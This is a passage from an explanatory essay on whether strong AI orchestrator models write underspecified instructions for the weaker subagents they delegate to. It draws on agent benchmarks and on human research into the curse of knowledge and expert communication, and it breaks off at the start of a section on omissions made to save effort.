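# Do stronger models write underspecified instructions for weaker models they delegate to?

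## How models delegate to weaker models

A large language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is a large language model running in a loop with tools. It reads a task, searches some files or runs a command, reads the output and chooses its next step, until it judges the task finished. In 2026, strong agents often plan a task, delegate pieces of it to other model instances, many of them smaller and cheaper, and combine the results. The strong agents write the instructions for each piece on their own.

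People who know a subject well tend to overestimate how much of it others know, a bias psychologists call the curse of knowledge. For the same reason, a strong model writing instructions for a weaker one might leave out information the weaker model needs. Testing this experimentally requires defining a few terms.

The orchestrator is the model that splits a task and delegates the parts. A subagent is a model instance that receives one part. Anthropic's guide *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes a subagent as an isolated instance that has its own context window (the text a model can take into account at one time) and returns only its result. The brief is the text the orchestrator gives the subagent, including any background. *Delegent* (Gu and Lin, 2026) uses the word in much the same way. The writer is the model that composes a brief, and the reader is the model that must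 carry it out. One model can be the reader of one brief and the writer of another, since a subagent may start subagents of its own.

### From task to report

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is a useful example because Anthropic documents in detail what one model passes to the other. Suppose a user tells a strong model that a program shows some dates a day late. The model reads several files and learns from one of them that the program stores dates in UTC, the world's reference time, and converts them to local time only for display. It traces the fault to the parser, the part of the program that turns text into dates. The repair looks routine, so the model starts a subagent on a small model with the brief "fix the date bug in the parser and keep the API stable".

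The small model starts with a fresh context, so it does not see the conversation with the user, the files the orchestrator has opened, or the skills (reusable sets of instructions) the orchestrator has loaded. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, Garg (2026) describes activating coding guidance in his main session and expecting the subagents to follow it. He then found that a skill reaches a subagent only if the orchestrator passes it on.

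Besides the orchestrator's brief, a subagent gets a system prompt with standing instructions for its type of work, and Claude Code usually adds the project's instruction files and a snapshot of the code repository's state. Two built-in subagents, Explore and Plan, start without these additions, to keep research quick and cheap. Most subagents would therefore see a line about UTC in the project's instruction file even if the brief omitted it, but they wouldn't automatically see the same line in a source file that the orchestrator happened to open.

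The subagent then runs its own loop. It can search the repository and may find the UTC convention itself, though this would take extra steps. Claude Code doesn't give any subagent the tool for asking the user questions. When the subagent stops, the orchestrator receives only the final report, not the searches, dead ends and test output behind it. The orchestrator can check the report and, with most types of subagent, send a follow-up message that resumes the same instance.

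Real briefs differ a good deal in how much they spell out. Gu and Lin built a harness, the software that runs a model's loop and tools, on top of Claude Code. They print the first brief that each of two strong models wrote for the same small reader. Both briefs were for a task to add module-loading flags to the interpreter of a programming language named ABS. The brief by OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol has 43 words. It lists areas of the code to inspect, forbids edits and asks for a short report with paths and line numbers. Claude Opus 5.5 first gives the repository's location and explains what the program is. It then asks specific questions, such as whether the program caches loaded modules and what type of key the cache uses. Across 50 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming jobs, Sol's briefs averaged about 45 words and Opus's about 130. These lengths alone don't show which kind of brief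 works better for a small reader.

Claude Code can also avoid relying on a written brief by using a fork, a subagent that inherits the entire conversation so far. But a fork runs on its parent's model. A user who wants a cheaper model has to use a subagent that starts with a fresh context, so the hand-off depends on what the orchestrator writes. The whole conversation might not fit in a smaller model's context anyway. In Gu and Lin's coding runs, the strong model could hold up to a million tokens (words or fragments of words), and the small models 131,000.

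### Why the reader is often a cheaper model

Price is the most obvious reason to delegate to a weaker model. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most powerful model for general use, costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. *Claude Haiku 5.5*, Anthropic's product page for its cheapest small model, lists prices of $0.10 and $0.50 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, an eightieth of Fable's. Longer prompts cost five times as much, or a sixteenth of Fable's price. Anthropic recommends having Fable or Opus plan the work and hand subtasks to Haiku.

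Most of an agent's cost comes from reading, because the agent rereads its whole context at every step, and the context grows with every tool call. An agent that adds 1,000 tokens per step reads 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second, and a total of n(n+1)/2 thousand over n steps. After a hundred steps, it has read about five million tokens, although its transcript is only 100,000 tokens long. If a subagent takes sixty of those steps in its own context and sends back a short report, the orchestrator reads 820,000 tokens over its forty steps and the subagent reads 1.83 million over its sixty. This cuts the reading cost by about half even if both run on the same model. If the subagent is a small model, its 1.83 million tokens are also billed at a lower price.

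Caching reduces the savings from delegation, because a vendor can store text that a model has already processed and charge less for reading it again. For Fable 5.2, the rate is $0.20 per million tokens, according to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*. Delegation can still save money. Gu and Lin, who counted caching on both sides, cut the strong model's bill on DeepSWE by two thirds.

Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about working with these models, describes a simple way to set this up. To spare his Fable allowance before a price rise, he told the model on 3 July to hand every coding task to a subagent on "an appropriate lower power model" and let it choose which one. Claude wrote the rule into a memory file, assigning substantive programming to Sonnet, a mid-range model, and mechanical edits to Haiku. The main model would keep design and judgement-heavy work and review the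 results. The file's only requirement for the wording of briefs is "a self-contained prompt". The strong model therefore chooses which model gets the task, writes the prompt, and decides whether it is self-contained.

In *How to cut the cost of running AI agents*, Mane (2026) similarly distinguishes judgment (deciding what is correct) from labor (carrying out something already specified). If one can write the acceptance check before a step runs, he counts the step as labor and assigns it to the cheapest model that passes the check. The scheme depends heavily on the specification, since the cheap model starts work only after the specification is written.

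By default, a model often delegates to another instance of itself rather than to a weaker model. In Claude Code, a user-defined subagent runs on the same model as the conversation that starts it unless someone picks another. The built-in Explore subagent is an exception, since many users get it on the less expensive Opus when the main conversation runs on Fable. OpenAI's *Subagents*, the documentation for its coding agent Codex, describes the same rule for custom subagents, which use the parent's model unless another is set. When Gu and Lin ran GPT-6.1-Sol without their harness's changes, it started subagents on 98% of the DeepSWE tasks, and every subagent was another instance of Sol.

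Garg offers a motive for that last habit, which saving money would not explain. He wants to protect the orchestrator's context. Everything in that context competes for the model's attention at every later step, so he wants file reads and failed attempts to stay with subagents he regards as disposable, while only the orchestrator builds up an understanding of the project. The better this works, the more project information the orchestrator has that the subagent reading its brief lacks.

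### Information gaps and capability gaps

The brief about the date bug leaves two things unstated, and they are missing in different ways.

The first is that the program stores dates in UTC. The orchestrator read this in a file that the subagent has not opened. This is an information gap, where the writer has seen facts that the reader has not. A subagent that mistakes the stored times for local times may "correct" them by shifting every value a few hours, which hides the error in one place and introduces it in others.

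The second concerns the words "keep the API stable". An API is the set of functions through which other programs use this one, including the names and order of their arguments. In many languages, a caller can pass an argument by name. If the parser's main function has an argument `tz` and the subagent renames it `timezone` to tidy the code, every program that writes `tz=` breaks, even though the function still computes the same thing. The strong model assumes that a stable API rules out such renaming, but the small model may conclude only that the function must keep its own name. This is a capability gap, which means that the writer can make inferences or take steps unaided that the reader cannot.

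If a fresh instance of the writer's own model received the same brief in place of the smaller model, it still wouldn't know how the program stores dates, so the information gap would remain. The capability gap would disappear because the new reader would understand what a stable API forbids. Sol delegating to Sol therefore faces only the information gap, whereas Fable delegating to Haiku may face both.

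The information gap and the capability gap also need different fixes. Stating the missing fact in a sentence closes the information gap for practically any reader. To close the capability gap, the writer has to notice the steps it would take without being told, and spell them out ("do not rename, reorder or remove arguments"). The number of such steps depends on the difference in capability between the models, which can be large. Working alone, Sol solved 29 of Gu and Lin's 50 DeepSWE tasks. On a sample of 30, a model with 27 billion parameters solved 5, and one with 2 billion solved none.

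In practice the gaps interact. A capable model given only the bare brief might identify a possible time-zone problem, search for the convention and find it within a few steps. A weaker model may miss the possibility, never search, and make an error because it lacks the convention.

### Four premises

The suspicion that strong models write underspecified instructions because of something like a curse of knowledge depends on four premises. Each could be false even if the ones before it are true.

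1. Briefs omit things that the reader needs.
2. The writer had those things.
3. The writer omitted them because it misjudged the reader, and not to save tokens or through carelessness.
4. The omissions grow with the writer's ability, or with the distance between the two models.

Every brief omits nearly everything, so premise 1 depends on what "needs" means. The date-bug brief omits the parser's programming language, which does no harm because any reader can see it in the files. The UTC convention counts as needed only if this reader, with these tools, would get the fix wrong without it.

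Premise 2 excludes cases where the orchestrator didn't know the missing information. An orchestrator that never opened the file about UTC will also leave UTC out of its brief, and the brief will fail in the same way, but the curse of knowledge isn't the cause. For facts, the orchestrator's transcript shows whether it had come across them. It is less clear when an orchestrator "had" an inference, such as the rule about argument names. The natural reading is that it had the rule if it would have followed it when making the repair itself.

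Premise 3 concerns the causes of underspecification, which the brief alone doesn't reveal. The same twelve words could come from a writer that overestimated what the reader knows and can do, or from one that was saving words because, at Anthropic's prices, an output token costs five times as much as an input token. Or the writer may have judged the reader accurately and failed to act on that judgment. These causes should respond to different treatments. Accurate information about the reader should help a writer that misjudged the reader but do little for one that was saving words, while a generous length allowance should do the reverse.

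Premise 4 has two versions that need separate tests. The first keeps the reader the same and makes the writer stronger, and the second keeps the writer the same and makes the reader weaker. The first is more contentious. A stronger writer makes more inferences without effort, so it could leave more out, but it may also be better at working out what a small model lacks. It could even get better in one respect and worse in another, for example by mentioning UTC more reliably than a weaker writer but giving less thought to whether the reader knows which changes a stable API rules out.

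## What makes an instruction underspecified for a given reader

A brief is underspecified for a reader if it omits a requirement that this reader will not reliably supply by itself. A requirement is anything the finished work must satisfy. It may depend on a fact, such as the program's use of UTC, or restrict how the reader does the work, as a ban on renaming arguments does. The definition mentions the reader because nobody can tell whether a brief says enough from its wording alone.

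The direct way to find out whether an instruction is underspecified for a given reader is to have that reader attempt the task. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted pieces from the instructions for long agent tasks and had agents attempt each shortened version several times. They classed a missing piece as outcome-critical if every attempt failed, divergent if some attempts succeeded and others ended differently, and benign if every attempt succeeded, since the agents had evidently worked it out.

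Whether an instruction is underspecified can depend on which agent reads it. On one set of tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 could each complete every task within three attempts when given full instructions. With one piece of the instructions missing, they completed 61%, 50% and 45% of the tasks, respectively. The sample was small and the order changed when two pieces were missing, so these figures don't establish a ranking of the models. They suggest that models that perform equally well with full instructions can differ in how well they fill in missing information.

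### Other ways for a brief to fail

A brief is ambiguous if its words have two or more definite readings. If the date program has both a set of functions and a web service, "the API" could mean either, and a reader that picks the wrong one will keep the wrong interface stable. Ambiguity does no harm to a reader that reliably picks the intended reading. It also tends to do less harm than missing information. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 48 tasks, giving them complete instructions for each task as well as versions with some information ambiguous or missing. The models succeeded in 76.5% of runs with complete instructions, 25.0% with an ambiguous goal and 12.5% with a missing goal.

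An instruction is vague when it doesn't set a sharp boundary. A reader told to make "a small change" knows that the size of the change is limited but not how large it can be. Pu and colleagues also tried replacing a piece of the instructions with vague words such as "the file" instead of deleting it. The vague versions often led agents to make confident wrong assumptions, while deletion sometimes let them notice that something was missing. Mentioning a requirement vaguely may therefore do more harm than omitting it.

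A brief can also be complete and wrong. If the date fault is in the code that displays dates, a brief that describes the parser repair in full detail directs every reader to the wrong code, and adding more detail won't help.

Finally, the task may be beyond the reader however good the brief is. Pu and colleagues guarded against this by choosing tasks on which their reference agents had shown some competence with full instructions, so that later failures would reflect the missing information. The boundary is blurry for delegated work because a writer can always add steps, up to supplying finished code that the reader only has to paste in. A task should therefore count as beyond the reader only if no brief would work unless the writer did most of the task while writing it.

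### A model with two probabilities

Suppose a task has n requirements and the brief states k of them. The reader obeys each stated requirement with probability s and supplies each unstated one with probability q. If success on one requirement is independent of success on the others, the probability of meeting all of them is

P = s^k × q^(n−k)

Suppose a hypothetical task has ten requirements and the brief states six. A strong reader that meets each stated requirement with probability s = 0.98 and each omitted one with probability q = 0.95 meets all ten with probability 0.98^6 × 0.95^4, or about 72%. For a weak reader with s = 0.95 and q = 0.70, the probability is about 18%. The two readers follow stated requirements almost equally well, so most of the difference comes from the four that the brief omits.

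| Reader | Six requirements stated | All ten stated |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (s = 0.98, q = 0.95) | 72% | 82% |
| Weak (s = 0.95, q = 0.70) | 18% | 60% |
| Weak, if the longer brief lowers s to 0.83 | – | 16% |

Stating all ten requirements raises the weak reader's success rate to about 60% if s, its chance of following each stated requirement, stays the same. But a longer list is harder to keep track of, which could lower s. If s falls to 0.83, the reader succeeds about 16% of the time, slightly less often than with the incomplete brief. The complete brief does better only if s stays above 0.84.

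A single value of q doesn't show which omissions matter. Suppose the weak reader supplies three of the four unstated requirements with probability 0.90 and the fourth with probability 0.10. The average is still 0.70, but the chance of meeting all ten requirements drops to 5%. Adding the fourth requirement to the brief raises that chance to 51%. A writer that knows which requirements its reader is likely to miss can therefore get most of the benefit of stating all four by adding one sentence.

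The model also assumes that failures on different constraints are independent, and the evidence on that is mixed. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 language models writing tasks with one to twelve constraints, such as an exact number of paragraphs or a forbidden letter, and checked each constraint with a program. The correlation between failures on two constraints averaged 0.067, where 0 means no relation. The constraints that did tend to fail together mostly depended on the same feature of the text. For example, an answer with the wrong number of sentences broke every rule that depended on the sentence count.

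Successes are far from independent in *Sanzaru* (2026), a benchmark in which teams of models use a manual to choose which wires to cut. Teams succeeded 79% of the time when they needed one cut and 52% when they needed five. Five independent cuts at the one-cut rate would all succeed only 31% of the time. The teams did better because a team that had worked out a procedure for the first cut could reuse it. Delegated programming probably falls somewhere between these cases. Whether a subagent understands the whole task affects many requirements at once, so for given average rates, it will meet all of them more often than the formula predicts.

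### How often models guess what a prompt omits

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured something close to both s and q. They collected 60 plausible requirements, 20 each for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. The requirements came from prompts already in use, brainstorming and the errors of smaller models. Each prompt in the main experiment listed ten of a task's 20 requirements, in rotation, so that the researchers could compare outputs with the same requirement stated and unstated. Programs and a language model checked the outputs, and the model's verdicts agreed with a human's 95.6% of the time.

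In 41.1% of cases, the three models tested met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. On average, leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6%. Models met 70.7% of unstated requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% of those that apply under certain conditions, such as warning a traveller about bad weather. They also met 65.2% of the requirements taken from existing prompts when these were left out, so people seem to write many instructions that models would have followed anyway.

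The reasoning model o3-mini guessed 44.7% of unstated requirements, about a fifth more than Llama-3.3-70B. This fits the assumption that stronger readers have a higher q, though the difference is much smaller than in the invented example.

Huang and colleagues' results fit that assumption less well. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna led the five models when the instructions were complete, but came fourth and fifth on average when some information was ambiguous or missing. DeepSeek V4 Flash then came first, with 24.8% against Sol's 17.0%. Runs that stopped to ask a question got no answer, which could have penalised careful models, but the order stayed the same when the researchers estimated how the models would have done with full answers.

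The type of requirement probably explains much of the disagreement. Yang and colleagues studied conventions that a well-trained model might follow by habit. Huang and colleagues removed facts and prohibitions, including from the tool descriptions where an agent might have found them. When they left out the constraints altogether, the models still finished 77.5% of the tasks, about as many as with complete instructions, but no run both finished the task and respected the missing constraints. Even a very capable reader can't obey an arbitrary rule it has no way of discovering, so a stronger reader should have an advantage mainly where there is a capability gap.

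Models' guesses about unstated requirements are also unstable. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the rate at which models met a requirement varied more than twice as much across prompts when it was unstated as when it was stated. With new versions of a model, the success rate for an unstated requirement fell by more than 20% in 5.9% of cases, almost twice as often as for a stated one.

### What happens when the prompt lists everything

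Stating every requirement doesn't fully solve the problem, because models can miss some when the list is long. Yang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B. When a prompt listed a single requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time on average. When it listed 19, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them and Llama met 79.7%. A few requirements conflicted, but the models also met many requirements with no obvious conflict less often. For example, GPT-4o became 81.3% less likely to use analogies and examples.

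When a task has many requirements, a small chance of missing each one becomes a large chance of missing at least one. If failures were independent, a reader that met each of 19 requirements 98.7% of the time would meet them all in 78% of attempts. That would fall to under 5% of attempts at a rate of 85.0% per requirement, and to a little over 1% at 79.7%. *SWE-IF* (2025) reports the same compounding effect in coding tasks, where most advanced models satisfied all their instructions less than half the time when given three or more.

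These results help to judge whether the invented drop in s from 0.95 to 0.83, or about 3% for each of the four added requirements, is realistic. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, Llama lost roughly 1% per added requirement. At that rate, the weak reader would meet all ten requirements about 37% of the time with the complete brief, twice as often as with the short one. In Vasileva's tests, each added constraint lowered the average success rate per constraint by almost 8%. At that rate, the weak reader would meet all ten about 2% of the time with the complete brief. Her constraints included puzzles such as making each sentence longer than the last, so Yang and colleagues' figure is probably the better guide to ordinary briefs. Their figure suggests that stating all ten requirements would usually help, although long prompts can overwhelm small models.

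Selecting which requirements to state may work even better. Yang and colleagues started from the prompts with 19 requirements and used an automatic search to choose which ones to include for Llama. The resulting prompts raised average accuracy by 3.8% and were more than 40% shorter.

### The same omission from two speakers

Whether a reader fills a gap correctly also depends on who wrote the instruction. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) had models build structures from coloured blocks by following instructions from two simulated speakers. Each speaker gave 20 instructions, 12 of which omitted either the colour or the number of blocks. The natural guess is that the missing detail is the same as in the previous structure. For example, if a speaker asks for a stack of three red blocks and then a yellow stack, the yellow stack should probably have three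 blocks too.

This guess was always right for the speaker named Pragmatic Pia, but for Literal Lisa it was right for only four of the 12 gaps. After each attempt, the model saw the structure the speaker had intended, so it could learn how far to trust each speaker.

The models received no examples and no instructions on how to treat omissions. With Pia, GPT-5.1 made the natural guess 98% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 92.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 88.8%. With Lisa, where that guess often failed, Claude still made it 92.4% of the time, while GPT fell to 79% and Gemini to 70%. GPT and Gemini seem to have switched partly to random guessing, which helps little when the instruction contains no clue to the right answer.

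Asking is the sensible response, and a second experiment let players do it. A correct structure earned ten points, a wrong one lost ten, and each question deducted five. Since a wrong structure scored 20 points less than a correct one, a question was worth asking whenever the guess had more than a one in four chance of being wrong. A good player would therefore ask Lisa about every gap and Pia about almost none.

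None of the models did this. Gemini asked each speaker about 12 questions, and Claude asked Lisa 9.5 and Pia 8.5. GPT asked almost none of either, even though it had reported clearly lower confidence in its guesses about Lisa's instructions in the first experiment. It got 73.1% of the structures right, compared with 85.6% for Gemini and 89.4% for Claude. In a related human study, participants who typed any questions did so in 37% of trials with Lisa and 28% with Pia, even though they got no answers.

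A terse writer can thus be a good one if it omits only what its reader will guess correctly. A strong model writing for a weaker one is in Pia's position if it knows the reader's habits and in Lisa's if it doesn't. The reader may be slow to tell which position the writer is in, and a subagent that starts with a fresh context has no history with the writer to learn from.

### Requirements that arrive late

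An orchestrator that notices an omission can send the subagent a follow-up message, but this may work less well than stating the requirement at the start. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) split complete instructions for six kinds of task into small pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, performance was on average 39% lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once. This was despite scoring that favoured the conversations, since a model could answer after every turn and got credit for its best answer.

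The splitting itself did little damage. Models that received all the pieces as a list in one message kept 95.1% of their original performance. The three weakest models kept only 86% to 92%, so rewording alone seems to hurt weaker models more.

Most of the loss came from inconsistency. On a given instruction, a model's score in its best tenth of runs fell by only about 16%, but the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled. Models tended to guess the missing details, produce a full solution too early and then keep it when new information contradicted it. In a smaller test with two models, splitting an instruction into two pieces was enough to cause the problem. The conversations were artificial, with a simulated user who never misspoke or gave up, so the 39% loss is better evidence that the weakness exists than of how large it is in practice.

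More recent models have the same weakness. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.2 scored 92.7% with complete instructions and 48.5% with piecemeal ones. The score rose to 72.6% when a second model rewrote the conversation as a single complete request. Liu and colleagues argue that the drop comes from missing information, which a larger model could not fix. That explanation seems doubtful here, because the user may have revealed every piece by the last turn.

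The model's own earlier guesses are a more likely cause. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that performance on maths problems split across turns partly recovers when the model no longer sees its previous replies. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) also restored 92% to 100% of small models' single-turn performance by training them to answer piecemeal requests as they would answer complete ones.

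Late instructions aren't always worse. In *SWE-IF*, models followed coding instructions better when they received them as successive edits than all at once, and each edit could target one part of the code. Laban and colleagues expect the greatest harm when each new piece of the instruction forces a change to the entire solution. This could happen if an orchestrator forgot to mention UTC and the subagent had already built its repair around local time. Starting a new subagent with a complete brief would probably be safer than correcting the old one.

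### A brief that suits one reader and not another

The brief "fix the date bug in the parser and keep the API stable" is a hard case for the definition. Suppose the project's instruction file mentions UTC, so both a strong and a small model know about it, and only the rule against renaming arguments is unstated. If the strong model leaves the names alone in 99 of 100 attempts and the small one does so in 40, the brief is adequate for the strong model and underspecified for the small one. This is true even of the small model's 40 successful attempts, because the definition concerns what the reader does reliably.

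Yang and colleagues instead call a prompt underspecified if it omits essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. By that definition, the date brief is arguably underspecified for both models, since it doesn't rule out a new argument name. This is a reasonable standard for someone whose prompt has to keep working when the model changes. But an orchestrator usually writes its brief for a known model, so it can leave out a requirement that the model meets 99 times in 100 without being told.

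The orchestrator also can't safely write every brief for the weakest reader, because an extra sentence that helps a small model could slightly hurt a large one. In the invented example with six requirements stated, adding a seventh helps the weak reader as long as s stays above about 0.91. For the strong reader, s has to stay above about 0.976, barely below its starting value of 0.98.

A brief can also become underspecified because its reader changes. When OpenAI replaced the May 2024 version of GPT-4o with the August version, the model became 48% less likely to make its output easy to skim if the prompt didn't ask for it. A prompt that could leave this request out for the May version was underspecified for the August version.

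## The curse of knowledge in human experts

Human experts also give instructions that leave out what the listener needs, and the curse of knowledge is only one possible reason.

Suppose an experienced programmer asks a trainee to fix a date parser and keep its API stable, but does not mention that the argument names must stay the same. At least four causes could explain the omission.

| Cause | What the programmer thinks | What might bring out the missing rule |
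|---|---|---|
| Misjudging the listener | The trainee knows that renaming an argument breaks other programs | Evidence of what trainees get wrong |
| Illusion of transparency | "Keep the API stable" makes the rule clear | A reading by someone who doesn't know what the programmer meant |
| Automated skill | Nothing, because leaving the names alone is a habit | Watching the programmer work, or asking about each choice |
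| Saving effort | The trainee may not know, but explaining takes too long | More time, or a reward for a good result |

People often use "curse of knowledge" for two different mistakes. A programmer instructing a trainee can misjudge what the trainee knows, or can misjudge how much the message conveys, which is called the illusion of transparency.

### Predicting what others know

Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989) introduced the term, which Robin Hogarth had suggested, in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*. They tested the usual assumption in economics that a well-informed person can work out what a less-informed person would conclude. They gave 51 students reports on eight little-known companies and asked them to predict each company's 1980 earnings per share. Other students later read the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings filled in, and had to estimate the first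 group's average prediction. This second group should have ignored the actual earnings, since the first group hadn't seen them.

Instead, their estimates tended to fall between the first group's prediction and the actual earnings. The paper describes this with a single number, w:

estimate = w × actual earnings + (1 − w) × first group's prediction

If w is 0, the informed person ignores the extra knowledge completely, and if w is 1, they act as if everyone had it. For example, if the first group predicted $3.40 and the company earned $3.66, someone with a w of 0.5 would guess that the first group had predicted $3.53.

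The error could arise with one company, Diamond Shamrock, which earned $3.37 per share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. According to the report, an acquisition had cut the 1979 figure by about 30 cents and should matter less in 1980. This remark stands out to someone who knows the 1980 result only because it explains that result, which the first group didn't know. That person may still think that any careful reader would add the 30 cents back and predict about $3.67.

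This experiment isolates misjudging the listener quite well. The informed students sent no message whose clarity they could overestimate, and they had no practised skill to describe. Students who guessed the first group's predictions without knowing the actual earnings showed no consistent bias, so the informed students' bias seems to have come from their extra knowledge.

The bias also persisted despite payment and feedback. Thirty-two informed students, working individually, earned a dollar for each estimate within 10% of the right answer. Thirteen also learned the first group's actual prediction after each guess, but overall they were no less biased than the other 19. Camerer and colleagues' conclusion that neither incentives nor feedback reduces the bias is a little too strong, because they had no unpaid group for comparison and the groups may have been too small to reveal a modest benefit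 from feedback.

Trading reduced the bias more. Two groups of nine students traded assets that paid out an earlier group's average prediction, and their estimates showed about half as much bias as those of students working individually. The less biased traders seemed to know that they were less biased, and they made slightly more than their share of the bids and offers, which may have guided the others. An expert who writes instructions alone doesn't get this kind of correction from other people.

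Experts can't easily fix the problem by remembering what they used to know, because the same bias affects memory. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who had learned how an event turned out couldn't accurately reconstruct what they would have expected beforehand, an effect known as hindsight bias.

Learning can also make it harder to tell which facts others will find difficult. In the four experiments of *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, participants studied trivia questions over several rounds and estimated what percentage of novices would know each answer. Their estimates got worse as they learned. Someone who struggles with a question can infer that others will too, but learning the answer removes that clue. Familiarity alone may cause some of the error. Birch and colleagues (2017) found that students who had seen questions earlier, but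 never the answers, thought more of their peers would know the answers.

In *The Curse of Expertise* (1999), Pamela Hinds asked people with different amounts of experience to predict how long novices would take to complete a task. Those with more expertise made worse predictions. They underestimated the time, and techniques meant to correct the error did little to help.

Hinds's study helps to distinguish misjudging the listener from automated skill. According to OpenSesame, a company that sells training courses, her experts divided the task into as many steps as beginners did but couldn't tell how hard each step would be to learn. If that is right, the experts had not lost track of the steps. But the task, saving a voicemail message on a mobile phone, takes only a few steps, and experts might leave out more when the procedure is long.

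### Messages that seem clearer than they are

The best-known demonstration of the curse of knowledge is probably an experiment from Elizabeth Newton's 1990 dissertation at Stanford. Some participants tapped the rhythm of well-known songs while others tried to name the songs. *Music Monday can you name that tune most likely not* (2019), a blog post, reports that listeners named three of 120 songs, or 2.5%. The tappers had predicted that listeners would name 50%.

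The tappers heard the melody in their heads as they tapped, so the taps seemed to convey more of the song than they did. They had no reason to think that the listeners already knew which song was coming. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the illusion of transparency than for misjudging what listeners know. Tapping also removes nearly everything that makes a song recognisable, so the gap between the predicted 50% and the actual 2.5% is weak evidence of how large the error would be in written instructions.

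Ordinary language produces the same illusion. Keysar and Bly (1995) taught one group of people that the forgotten idiom "the goose hangs high" meant the future looks good, and another group that it meant the future looks gloomy. Each group thought an uninformed listener would be more likely to take the idiom in the sense they had learned. Both groups had the same words, so at least one group was reading into them a meaning that a listener couldn't have found there.

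Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, had people say ambiguous sentences such as "The man is chasing a woman on a bicycle" while trying to convey one particular meaning. The speakers consistently overestimated how often their listeners understood. Overhearers who knew the intended meaning did not systematically make this mistake. Producing the message oneself therefore seems to have contributed to the error, since knowing the meaning wasn't enough to cause it here.

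That result partly conflicts with the idiom experiment, whose participants also weren't speakers but still overestimated. However, they had learned only one meaning of an unfamiliar phrase, while an overhearer can often notice both meanings of an ordinary ambiguous sentence.

The University of Chicago Chronicle reports that speakers overestimated how well listeners understood them more when the grammar was ambiguous than when a single word was. According to Henly, they realised that intonation can't show which sense of a word they meant. But when the grammar was ambiguous, they still believed that their intonation had worked, even after a warning.

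Written messages lack intonation. *Egocentrism over e-mail* (Kruger et al., 2005) found across five experiments that people overestimate how well they communicate by e-mail. Two of the experiments suggest that this happens because people struggle to set aside their own perspective, since they "hear" the tone they intend as they write. A brief is also written, though these experiments concerned emotion and tone rather than technical requirements.

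Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010) argue in *The closeness-communication bias* that people overestimate how well they communicate, and do so more with friends than with strangers. A speaker who is similar to a listener may therefore check less carefully, even when the listener lacks the fact at issue.

### Hospital hand-offs

Hospital hand-offs resemble delegation more closely than any of these laboratory tasks. When a doctor who has been following a patient goes off duty, a colleague takover and must act on what the first doctor chose to pass on. Chang and colleagues (2010) asked the interns on both sides of such hand-offs about their patients. For 60% of the patients, the incoming intern did not identify what the departing intern considered the most important information. The departing interns were unaware of this and rated the hand-offs as high quality.

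The two doctors had similar training, so they differed mainly in what information they had. A gap in capability would presumably add more misunderstandings. The 60% covers more than omissions, since an incoming intern could have heard the key fact and failed to see that it mattered more than the rest. A brief can fail in the same way if it mentions the UTC convention among ten less important details.

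Listeners may add to the problem by not realising that they need to ask a question. *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* reports that people overestimated how well they understood a speaker. Native Italian speakers did so more when listening to Spanish than to a Chinese dialect, and the reverse was true of native Mandarin speakers. Partial understanding seems to feel like full understanding, so an expert can't take a lack of questions as proof that the instructions were clear.

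### Skills that experts can't put into words

Experts sometimes omit things even when they know exactly how little the listener knows. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe how practice turns slow, conscious steps into fast, automatic ones. The expert performs better but loses awareness of how the skill breaks down into steps. As a result, experts' accounts of their general strategies are often incomplete and sometimes wrong, so researchers who build computer models of expert judgment have to combine several methods.

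The psychologist Adriaan de Groot (1965) concluded that experienced chess players come to see directly what they once had to infer. If a master no longer makes the inference, they have to reconstruct it to explain a move. Asking the master to think harder about beginners may not help, because the master could know exactly what a beginner understands and still not notice that the explanation skips a step.

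Automated skill might also explain why experts' instructions tend to be abstract. In *Bothered by Abstraction* (Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer, 2001), experts and beginners instructed novices in wiring an electronic circuit. The experts made more abstract and advanced statements and fewer concrete ones than the beginners did. In a second study, novices instructed by beginners did better on the same task than those instructed by experts, and reported fewer problems with the instructions.

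When the novices moved to a different task in the same domain, those taught by experts did better, apparently because abstract concepts carry over from one circuit to another. The best instructions for a single job may therefore be less useful for learning to do others. A subagent usually does only one job, so the weaker performance of the expert-taught novices on the original task is more relevant to delegation than their later advantage. That advantage could still matter if the job differs from the brief. A subagent told why an API should stay stable could handle a case that a list of forbidden changes doesn't mention.

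The wiring study doesn't fully separate the causes. Hinds and colleagues suggest that experts organise their knowledge so abstractly that it is hard to convey. This is close to the explanation that experts' skills have become automatic, but experts might also speak abstractly because they wrongly think novices can follow.

According to TrainingZone, a trade site for corporate trainers, one experiment had some expert guitarists turn their instruments round and play with their hands swapped before advising beginners, to make their skill less automatic. The beginners found their advice more specific and encouraging. This suggests that experts can put more into words once a skill stops being automatic. But playing badly also reminds experts what beginners go through, so the exercise could equally have helped by correcting their misjudgment of beginners. The beginners' opinion of the advice also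 doesn't show whether it improved their playing.

### Leaving things out to save effort

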